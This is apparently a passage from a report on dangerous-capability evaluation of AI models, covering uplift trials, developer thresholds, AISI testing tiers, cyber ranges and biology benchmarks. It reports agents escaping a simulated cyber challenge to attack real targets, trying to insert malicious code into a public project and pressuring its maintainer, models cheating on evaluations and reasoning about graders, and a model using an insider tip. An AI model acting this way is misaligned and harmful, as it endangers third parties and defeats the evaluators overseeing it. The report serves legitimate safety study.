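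OpenAI chose 8 based on a judgement about the scoring scale, not on an estimate of how many more attacks might succeed. It also tried a threshold of 7, which gave similar results, and thresholds of 9 and 10, which too few people reached on most tasks for a useful analysis. OpenAI concluded that it did not yet know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. It had also found that step-by-step methods were already easy to find online, which suggested that other obstacles, such as access to a laboratory, mattered more.

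Few developers have run trials like this since. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI, presumably because it covered more recent models.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These protections included filters that block dangerous biology answers and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the lower ASL-2 standard and released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025.

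| Evidence | Anthropic's line | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more is significant extra risk | About 2.1× | 2.53× |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 69.7% | 83% and 72% on two tasks |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Expert probing | No fixed line | Better knowledge in places, but critical errors | Substantially more risk in places, but critical errors |

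For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials with its own employees and with outside participants. Both groups had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Employees averaged 27% without it and 57% with it, and one employee with the model reached 91%. Beforehand, Anthropic had announced internally that an average of 80% with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that a score below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. Both groups' averages with the model fell between these thresholds.

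Some experts saw notable improvements in the model's knowledge of parts of the process, while others thought it made too many critical errors for a complete attempt to succeed. These views are compatible, because a model can improve on each step without enabling anyone to complete the process. Anthropic's testing team and a second team that criticised its work exchanged several rounds of comments before the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decided to keep the model at ASL-2. The deciding factor seems to have been that no participant in either trial produced a convincing plan without a critical failure. However, Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

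Anthropic's Opus 4 trial used groups of eight to ten people. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The ratio of 2.53× was below the 2.8× limit, and all participants again made critical errors. On a strict reading, the trial gave no reason to impose ASL-3, but Anthropic decided the result was too close to the limit to rule it out.

This was the right way to read such a small trial. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the other group's 63% would have given a ratio of 2.86×, above the limit. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 points for each group. If that is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.7× to 3.6×.

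The rubric added more uncertainty. After Deloitte updated it, the estimated uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53×, compared with about 2.1× in that model's own card. Some of this difference may come from which participants Anthropic counted, but the difference is twice as large as the gap between Opus 4's score and the limit.

The trial could not have produced an uplift of 5× either. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using the model would have given a ratio of only 4×. Anthropic also listed an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. The trial could have reached this if it meant the average score with the model, but not if it meant the difference between the two averages, which could be at most 0.75.

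The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one of the long virology tasks, though Anthropic counted its best results over five attempts. It did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the weapons questions, but Anthropic considered those scores unreliable because of the human grading. The Opus 4 card lists 18 correct answers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own card does. Deloitte's experts found substantially greater risk in parts of the process. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers said the model performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

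After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it hadn't established that they were necessary. It could therefore apply them to Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous, as long as the tests failed to rule that out. The protections were also ready by then. A company that would have had to delay a release by six months to build them might have concluded from the same 2.53× result that they weren't needed.

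Laboratory evidence could have made the decision easier, but there was very little. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped with basic laboratory work. But the internet-only group did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to improve on its results. Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study with novices.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that older models such as Opus 4 were not capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. This doesn't show that the 2025 ASL-3 precautions were unnecessary, since they were about people with only basic training, and a model that is of little use to a virologist can still greatly help someone who has never worked with a virus.

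### Decisions after the tests saturate

By the end of 2025, Anthropic could no longer use benchmarks alone to rule out that its strongest models had reached the next capability threshold. For Claude Opus 4.5, it had to rely on expert judgement and internal surveys. It also ran an uplift trial for the higher ASL-4 threshold, and had outside experts and the US government's testing centre probe the model.

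In 2026, Anthropic used two new categories, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Claude Mythos Preview scored 81% and 94% on the long virology tasks, according to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on its system card. Both scores are above the 80% line that Anthropic had used to rule in ASL-3, but they are weak evidence about CB-2, because following a known method well and inventing a new one are different abilities.

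Anthropic instead relied on the kinds of mistakes Mythos Preview made. The model tended to over-engineer its plans and had trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. In one trial, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in a virology protocol, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. Participants averaged one more error with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that a difference of that size may be noise.

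In June, Anthropic still placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reached the CB-2 threshold mainly by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts. It therefore treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 and applied the same expanded biological safeguards as for its Fable models.

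The comparison saves much expert time, but it makes the decision about Opus 5.5 depend on the one about Mythos 5.1, which was based on ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts. A chain of such comparisons could also hide a large change. If each of five models is 10% better than the last, each comparison shows only a small improvement, but the fifth model is about 60% better than the one the experts assessed. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" in 2025, when it could only compare a model with earlier models on a set of creative biology questions. Checking for specific weaknesses helps, because evaluators should notice when one has disappeared, even if the latest improvement was small. But someone still has to decide how many must disappear before the model counts as CB-2.

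Anthropic still uses a numerical criterion for AI research and development, which is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Its internal measures don't show that for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also considers whether the model could substitute for its research scientists and engineers, which is closer to an expert opinion. It asked the same question about Claude Opus 5 in July.

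OpenAI has also used expert judgment directly in its decisions, including experts' ratings of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before their release. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk class for biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI argues that it can't wait for a biological attack to learn what level of safeguards is sufficient. That rules out the most obvious way to check whether a threshold is set correctly.

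### Fixed numbers and expert judgement

The best argument for setting a threshold before testing is that the people who interpret the results often want to release the model and, without a prior commitment, can find a reason to dismiss almost any score. According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), planning tests and thresholds early also lets a company have safeguards ready in time to avoid delaying a release. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that national AI institutes, including the UK's, host these commitments securely and review the methods before anyone collects data.

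But a numerical threshold is only as reliable as the test used to measure it, and the uplift trials of 2025 had trouble distinguishing 2× from 3×. Numbers also provide less accountability if outsiders can't see them, and Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results because they are sensitive. Companies also sometimes change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. A better threat model is a good reason to change a threshold, but a company that changes one as its models approach it should expect suspicion.

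Experts can recognise that one fatal mistake matters more than ten small ones, which an average score hides. However, the developer chooses the experts and decides what to conclude from their reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3 but argued that the company's process for such decisions was "breaking down" and might not get the next one right. His worry is reasonable, because an expert judgement that a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold is hard to check when nobody has specified what evidence would show that it had.

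Developers can fix much of the expert procedure in advance too. They can choose the number of experts and the rating scale, and state which ratings would trigger stronger safeguards. They can also have each expert work with the new model and an older one, without knowing which is which, and say which gave more dangerous help. With ten experts and no real difference between the models, eight or more would pick the new model only about 5% of the time. The older model should stay the same from one release to the next, so that small improvements add up in the comparison.

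A developer can also let either test scores or expert judgment trigger further action. In its cybersecurity tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic planned to run the hardest tasks if the model succeeded on medium-difficulty tasks in at least three categories, including two that Anthropic considered critical, or if experts judged that the model significantly increased what unsophisticated attackers could do. A similar rule could require safeguards if the model scored high or if a panel of experts was worried. This would produce more false alarms, and filters that block legitimate biologists do real harm. But a developer can remove filters that further testing shows are unnecessary, whereas it can't undo help that a model has already given to an attacker.

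## How government institutes combine probing and testing

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI tests models from several companies, but it isn't a regulator, and the companies decide whether to release a model. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game its tests. But it has outlined how its experts and automated tests work together, and some of its results show what the experts added.

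### Early work with outside specialists

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, AISI and the security company Trail of Bits studied how much language models could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. Trail of Bits' experts divided an attack into stages and each stage into tasks. They scored the models against experts on each task, and concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), these findings depended on the experts' judgement, and nobody measured how well people did without a model.

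A list of tasks helps experts notice what they haven't tried yet, but some kinds of help, such as explaining why the last step went wrong, don't belong to any single task. AISI saw such help in other work before the summit. Models mostly gave users about the same information as search engines, but in some cases they could also coach users and help solve problems as they arose. Models were also frequently wrong, so AISI warned that they might make a novice less capable.

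By October 2024, AISI was using automated tests to assess how well models gave instructions, coached users and helped with troubleshooting. It may have chosen these skills because coaching was the main advantage over search engines that it had seen in models in 2023.

AISI also compared models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%.

### Scenario-based and goal-based probing

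AISI's experts probe models in two ways. In scenario-based probing, they start with a scenario, such as committing a particular crime, and check how well the model helps with steps they specified in advance. In goal-based probing, they give the model a broad aim, such as "make a lot of money", and explore how far it can get.

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a model could organise a school trip to the seaside. For scenario-based probing, she would list the steps (booking a coach, working out the cost per child, writing to parents and planning for rain) and try the model on each. For goal-based probing, she would ask it to get 30 children to the beach and back, and see what it did. It might suggest a cheaper train or forget to check the tides, neither of which was on her list.

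Scenario-based probing is easier to turn into a formal test because each step can become a task. Goal-based probing is better for finding steps missing from the threat model, but it is harder to score because two models may take completely different approaches to the same goal.

A demonstration by METR at the 2023 summit resembled goal-based probing. The researchers told an AI agent, a model that can use software tools and act over many steps, to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered, and gave it no other input. In one run, the agent couldn't finish setting up an email account or a fake website, but it researched the student accurately and drafted an email to him, which a single pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

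AISI has since found ways to test some criminal scenarios on a larger scale. In early 2026, it published a framework for measuring how much models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

### Three tiers of testing

In February 2024, the AI Security Institute said it ran automated tests first, which it described as broad but shallow, and used them to find capabilities worth exploring with experts. In October 2024, it described a more detailed version of this process, with three tiers.

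| Tier | When AISI uses it | What it involves | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | To look for possible concerns quickly | Automated tests in many areas | A few days for the tests; one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2. Standard | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant improvement on the best earlier models | Prompts and tools adapted to the model, a closer look at individual successes and failures, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
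| 3. Elevated | After a large jump in capability or worrying results in Tier 2 | Full expert probing and sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

AISI described the tiers as a work in progress and an ideal to aim for, so not every model will have gone through them in this way. The schedule is also hard to fit into the time developers allow. If "several weeks" means three, the full sequence takes five to seven weeks. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, which would barely be enough for Tier 1. AISI was considering doing most of the testing on a similar model that was available earlier, but it wasn't sure how to define "similar" or check that the results carried over.

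Each tier can miss worrying capabilities. If Tier 1 picked up 80% of them and Tier 2 picked up 90% of those, only 72% would reach the full expert review. AISI could estimate the real figure by occasionally having experts probe a model that raised no concern in Tier 1. This would usually seem wasteful, but without it AISI has little chance of learning what its automated tests miss.

AISI starts with automated tests when it examines a particular model, but it first develops those tests from threat models, with rubrics written by domain experts. It then revises the threat models in light of the results. For example, it found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. A low score in one area is therefore weak evidence of how much the model could help an attacker in another, so the tests have to cover each area in the threat model.

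AISI also suggests taking some test prompts directly from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. These recordings are also seeds, and they are useful because an expert pretending to be a beginner may find it hard to forget what they know and ask unrealistically good questions.

### Preregistration

AISI follows a process similar to preregistration in science, in which researchers record their hypotheses and methods before they collect data so that they can't adjust them later to suit the results. Before AISI gets access to a model, its staff design and review the tests and approve a draft of the report. The draft includes the threat models, tasks, baselines, scoring rules and the kinds of headline claims that the results might support. AISI also sets guidelines for elicitation in advance, but leaves the final prompts and tool settings open because they depend on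 the model.

Checking tests before running them on the model mainly saves time. A developer may want to release the model within weeks, and reviewers can't check a new test properly in that time. It also protects the results from bias, because evaluators who see the model's answers first may come to regard the tasks it failed as unfair.

But tests that AISI finalizes before a model arrives can draw only on what AISI learned from earlier models and from people. If the model has a new ability, the preregistered tests will probably miss it, and an expert who explores the model freely is more likely to find it. Under the tier system, though, experts do most of their probing only after the tests have found something. The two rules therefore work well when a model has improved at familiar tasks, but less well when it is good at something new.

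Evaluators can reduce this problem by setting aside some expert time for every model, whatever the automated tests find. If the experts discover something, the evaluators can write a new test for it and report the results separately as exploratory, as many scientists do with analyses they hadn't planned. They can then include the test in the fixed set for the next model.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

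In late 2024, the UK institute and its US counterpart worked together to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Each institute ran its own tests and helped the other interpret its findings.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists "qualitative probing" among the institutes' methods and defines it as a scientific expert reviewing a model as it operates, to understand its abilities and limits in more detail. It uses "red teaming" more narrowly than usual, to mean only machine learning experts' attempts to get past the model's safeguards. The clearest published example of probing comes from the UK's cybersecurity tests.

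Those tests consisted of 47 challenges in which an agent had to find a piece of text, called a flag, hidden in a computer system. A program could score them by checking the flag. Experts rated the difficulty of each challenge by the skill a person would need. At the "apprentice" level, which corresponds to one to three years of professional experience, the new Sonnet solved 36% of 14 challenges within ten attempts, compared with 29% for the previous version. That is a difference of about one challenge, which is too small to tell which version was better.

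UK experts then looked more closely at three challenges that Sonnet had failed, to find out how little human help the model needed to succeed. In one method, they put hints about the solution in the prompt. In the other, they followed the model's work and could approve, edit or redo each step, or give it advice when it got stuck.

US AISI and UK AISI report that Sonnet still didn't complete any of the three tasks, but it failed at different points. In the hardest, it consistently found two of the target's three weaknesses but showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, which was the core of the task, even with extra hints. In another, it sometimes identified the right weakness but couldn't write a working program, even when an expert gave it the correct strategy and part of the code. In the last, it explored the network successfully and made a correct plan once it understood the task,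 but it couldn't carry out the plan.

The automated tests had counted all three challenges simply as failures. The probing showed that Sonnet was often better at working out what to do than at doing it. A skilled programmer who didn't know where to start might have found it useful, while a beginner who needed working code would not. That difference matters for a threat model. An evaluator could also use the probing to improve the test, because the point where an expert has to step in is a natural place to divide a long task into stages that earn partial credit.

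The experts' help resembles the hints that researchers gave GPT-4 in the TaskRabbit run, where the help made it hard to tell what the model could do by itself. In the UK tests, the model had already tried each task without help, and the experts wanted to measure how much help it needed. But three tasks is a small sample, and the institutes didn't report how much help a different expert would have given or whether an older model would have got as far. They recommended more probing of this kind.

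In the software tests, every model scored zero on a task to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. When UK staff read through what the models had done, they saw that Sonnet tried a wider variety of solutions than the others but tended to submit the first reasonable idea without testing it on a small part of the data. A programmer could correct that habit with one line of instructions, so the zero may reflect how the evaluators set up the agent more than what Sonnet could do with a person's help.

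Staff also reviewed results at other stages, so an automated score can include quite a lot of human judgement. Before the main tests, both institutes ran the agents on a separate set of practice tasks and fixed the technical problems they found. In biology, the US institute read the agent's logs, identified common errors and adjusted the software tools it had given Sonnet. With these tools, Sonnet did better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. After the main cybersecurity tests, UK staff found that the agent had sometimes discovered a flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. They counted these answers as correct and rewrote the instructions.

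### The joint tests of o1

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the US institute brought in cybersecurity specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and biology specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

The cybersecurity specialists read transcripts of the models' attempts at Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and on each model's strengths and weaknesses at the real-world tasks that raise concern. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe this review but don't report what the specialists concluded.

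o1 solved 45% of the challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. It solved every challenge that any other model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. An attacker might gain a lot from this or almost nothing, depending on how much the puzzles resemble real systems. The specialists could have said how much an attacker would gain. There may have been good security reasons to withhold their opinions, but it is a pity that readers have no expert interpretation of the scores.

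The UK institute didn't publish any probing of o1 like its probing of Sonnet. It said that further elicitation and manual probing would have been more informative if there had been more time. For one ability, it relied on findings from an earlier model, o1-preview, which could warn users when an action might trigger security alerts and advise them on how to avoid triggering them. Since o1 did better in the automated tests in that area, the institute judged that it could probably do the same. This was a reasonable guess, but better scores on one set of tasks don't guarantee that o1 kept every related ability, and repeating the original questions would have been an easy check.

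The two reports also show that a formal test is less stable than it looks. The new Sonnet solved 36% of the UK's apprentice-level challenges in the November report and 46% in the December report. The set had shrunk from 14 challenges to 13, and solving 5 of 14 and then 6 of 13 would account for the change. The December report's summary also puts o1 at 46%, while its detailed results and the blog post put it at 36%. With so few challenges, a ten-point difference between two models is too small to show that one is more capable.

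### From single models to trends

In June 2025, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes have kept testing models, and much of what the UK institute has published since then covers trends and comparisons between models.

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of the institute's evaluations. Tracking trends requires formal tests, which evaluators can repeat in the same way on every model. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded the trends it had found earlier.

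A fixed test can also give a misleading trend. Evaluators usually limit how much computing an agent may use on each task. When AISI raised the limits in 2026, it found that this changed both the models' measured abilities and the apparent rate of progress. If newer models make better use of extra computing than older ones, a limit that was generous in 2024 will hide part of their progress. Evaluators must then choose between keeping the old limit, so that scores remain comparable, and raising it to find out what the new models can do. Testing with both limits for a while would show how much the choice affects the results.

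AISI also built cyber ranges, larger simulations in which an agent has to attack a network over many steps. It tested Claude Mythos Preview on them in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from beginning to end. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that recent gains weren't limited to a single family of models.

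In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They found that it was behind the leading closed US models in cybersecurity. This comparison is useful for governments, but it doesn't show that Kimi K3 is safe, since a model can trail the leaders and still exceed a capability threshold.

Earlier in 2026, AISI had found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This gap limits how long evaluators have to act on an expert's discovery. If an expert finds a dangerous cyber ability in a new closed model, a test that takes a year to build may be ready only after open-weight models have the same ability.

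Long automated tests have also created new work for experts. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations. A program that only checks the final answer can't distinguish a model that cheated from one that solved the problem, so someone has to examine how the model reached its answer. AISI has published software to help evaluators search and interpret agents' transcripts. An expert reading a transcript can't ask follow-up questions, as she could when talking to a model, but she can still notice behaviour that the test's writers hadn't thought of.

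### The unsanctioned attacks of 2026

AISI's most surprising observation of 2026 came from an automated test. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. Agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had gone beyond the simulated network and targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

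AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the models' full capabilities. Staff then reviewed all the runs, using automated searches and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

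On AISI's figures, Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). AISI rightly said that it couldn't yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other conditions. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The number of actions also depends partly on how the reviewers divided up one long episode. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

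In September, AISI published an evaluation to measure this kind of behaviour. It placed models in simulations and recorded how often, without being asked, they carried out a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on). AISI found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The evaluation probably grew out of the July incident, since it measures the same kind of attack and AISI published it two months later. This evidence is circumstantial, though. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported incidents with their own agents that summer, which gave AISI another reason to study the problem.

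Whatever its origin, the simulation lets evaluators learn things they couldn't learn from the incident. They can start every run from the same conditions, so no agent benefits from what an earlier one left behind, and they can check that a permitted solution exists. They can also repeat the test many times without endangering anyone. The behavior occurred in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 live runs. Even if those runs had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 15%. With several hundred simulated runs, evaluators could estimate a rate much more precisely.

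The rate in a simulation may be higher or lower than the rate in the real world. AISI couldn't establish how far the agents in July believed they were in a fictional exercise. A model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it expects to be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how evaluators will grade or reward it. OpenAI also cautions that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

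AISI had dealt with a similar problem at the 2023 summit. Its partner Apollo Research had put a model in charge of a fictional company's investments, and the model used an illegal insider tip 70% of the time. AISI pointed out that this single example couldn't show how often a model would do so in real use. Likewise, the simulated attacks are evidence that Astra attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models under these conditions, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would attack in an ordinary office.

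The simulation also differs from most tests that come from expert probing because it measures what a model tends to do, not just what it can do. A model might be able to carry out such an attack every time but attempt it in only a few runs when not asked to. To learn how many of the other runs reflect restraint rather than a lack of skill, evaluators would need a separate test in which they instruct the model to attack the simulated target.

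### Nuclear expertise and a safeguard

Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has experts who can recognise a dangerous question about weapons design. Much of what they know is secret, so a company can't hire academics to write an equivalent test.

NNSA experts probed Anthropic's Claude models, and in 2025 this work led to a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It also led to synthetic conversations for testing the classifier, and evaluators can share and reuse these without exposing private conversations or secret information.

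Here too, probing led to a test, but the test measures a safeguard rather than Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons. A high score would mean that the classifier usually recognises dangerous conversations. Claude could become far more knowledgeable without changing that score, and even a perfect classifier would be of little value if Claude had no dangerous knowledge to protect.

The test also depends on how closely the synthetic conversations resemble real ones. A student asking about reactors and someone planning a weapon may use many of the same words, and a language model that writes test examples may make the difference too obvious.

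When a danger is rare, a classifier can do well on a test and still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags in ordinary use. Suppose it catches 95% of worrying conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects are worrying, it will flag 95 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of worrying and harmless conversations, about 99% of its flags would be correct. Developers therefore need to check the classifier on ordinary traffic as well, where experts can review the flagged conversations and add the mistakes to the next version of the test.

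## What is lost when an anecdote becomes a score

Even a test with a clear definition, a piloted rubric and a fair grader can leave out much of what worried the expert. Some omissions are deliberate, since a fixed test has to hold most things constant. But the omissions can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the best remedy depends on what is missing.

### The back-and-forth of a conversation

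Most formal tests leave out the follow-up questions that an expert would ask. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others on four tests of biological knowledge. The models had to answer each question in a single turn, without tools. A wrong answer therefore scored zero whether the model would have corrected it after one follow-up question or was thoroughly confused.

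A test without follow-up questions can also make a model look more useful than it is. Specialists write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that people often treat the scores as a guide to how much a model would help novices, who may not ask such good questions or spot a wrong answer.

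One remedy is to simulate the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes mental health tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to what it says. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. Evaluators could similarly simulate a confused beginner in a laboratory and rerun the test on every new model. But if a language model plays the beginner, it may recognise good advice that a real beginner would ignore, so evaluators should check its behaviour against recordings of real beginners.

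*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes running uplift studies only occasionally and using benchmark scores to estimate uplift in between:

U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + …

Here U is the uplift ratio, BM₁ and BM₂ are a model's scores on two benchmarks, and the weights β₁ and β₂ come from earlier studies with people. If the estimated U exceeds a preset limit, the developer runs a new study. Estimating uplift this way would save a lot of time, but developers have published so few uplift studies that the weights would be little better than guesses. The estimates would also be least reliable for a model much stronger than any in the earlier studies.

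### Practical know-how

Experienced scientists know many things they have never written down, such as what healthy cells look like or which step of a published method tends to go wrong. An expert may be alarmed when a model seems to have this tacit knowledge, but a test writer can include only the part that someone can put into words or a picture.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is one of the best-known attempts to turn expert probing into a score. It has 322 questions, some with an image, and for each one a model must pick all the true statements from a list of four to ten. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI uses 31% as its threshold, and Astra scored about 56%.

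The scoring rule makes Astra's lead over the average expert look much larger than it is. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, a virologist who judged 78% of statements correctly would get all six right on only about 22% of questions, while a model that judged 91% correctly would do so on about 56%.

SecureBio released a second version of the test in July 2026, with 279 questions. Reflection AI used the 107 that don't require images. Experts averaged 21.1% on those questions, while the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and Beam scored 52%, so anyone can download a model that scores more than twice the expert average. Reflection AI cautions that the test doesn't measure whether a model's help improves anyone's laboratory work.

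OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to test practical knowledge that models couldn't have found online. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. They wrote three questions for each procedure, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold. Astra scored 48%. OpenAI is considering retiring the test because it may be close to saturation. This is surprising, since the model still gets about half the questions wrong.

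It isn't clear how far these tests measure tacit knowledge. Astra scored 41% on OpenAI's open-response version of ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published procedures, and did better on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished ones. Human experts did worse on TroubleshootingBench, with an 80th-percentile score of 36%, compared with 54% on ProtocolQA. If unwritten knowledge were the main obstacle for models, they should find the unpublished procedures harder. Differences in style or grading between the two tests may matter more than whether a procedure is public.

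Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. OpenAI has an unpublished set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, written with Gryphon Scientific, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct. This implies that it got 38 right and 6 wrong, and refused or evaded 16. If it had answered those 16 as accurately as the others, it would have scored 86%. Running the same questions on a helpful-only version would be better than relying on that assumption.

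### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A laboratory trial can test know-how that doesn't fit into a written question. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Participants had a list of goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose these models partly for their scores on tests such as ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, and switched off the safety filters.

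The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models more than doubling it.

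The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. The top of the interval is slightly below the 2.8× that Anthropic treated as acceptable in 2025, but this offers little reassurance, because one more success in the group with models would have raised the top to about 3×.

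Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, which just missed statistical significance. More people in the group with models reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial's best single estimate comes from an analysis that Hong and colleagues planned after seeing the data. They pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

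The participants' experience helps explain why good test scores didn't lead to more success. The models could give them step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, so they may have missed help with problems that are easier to show than describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching someone else.

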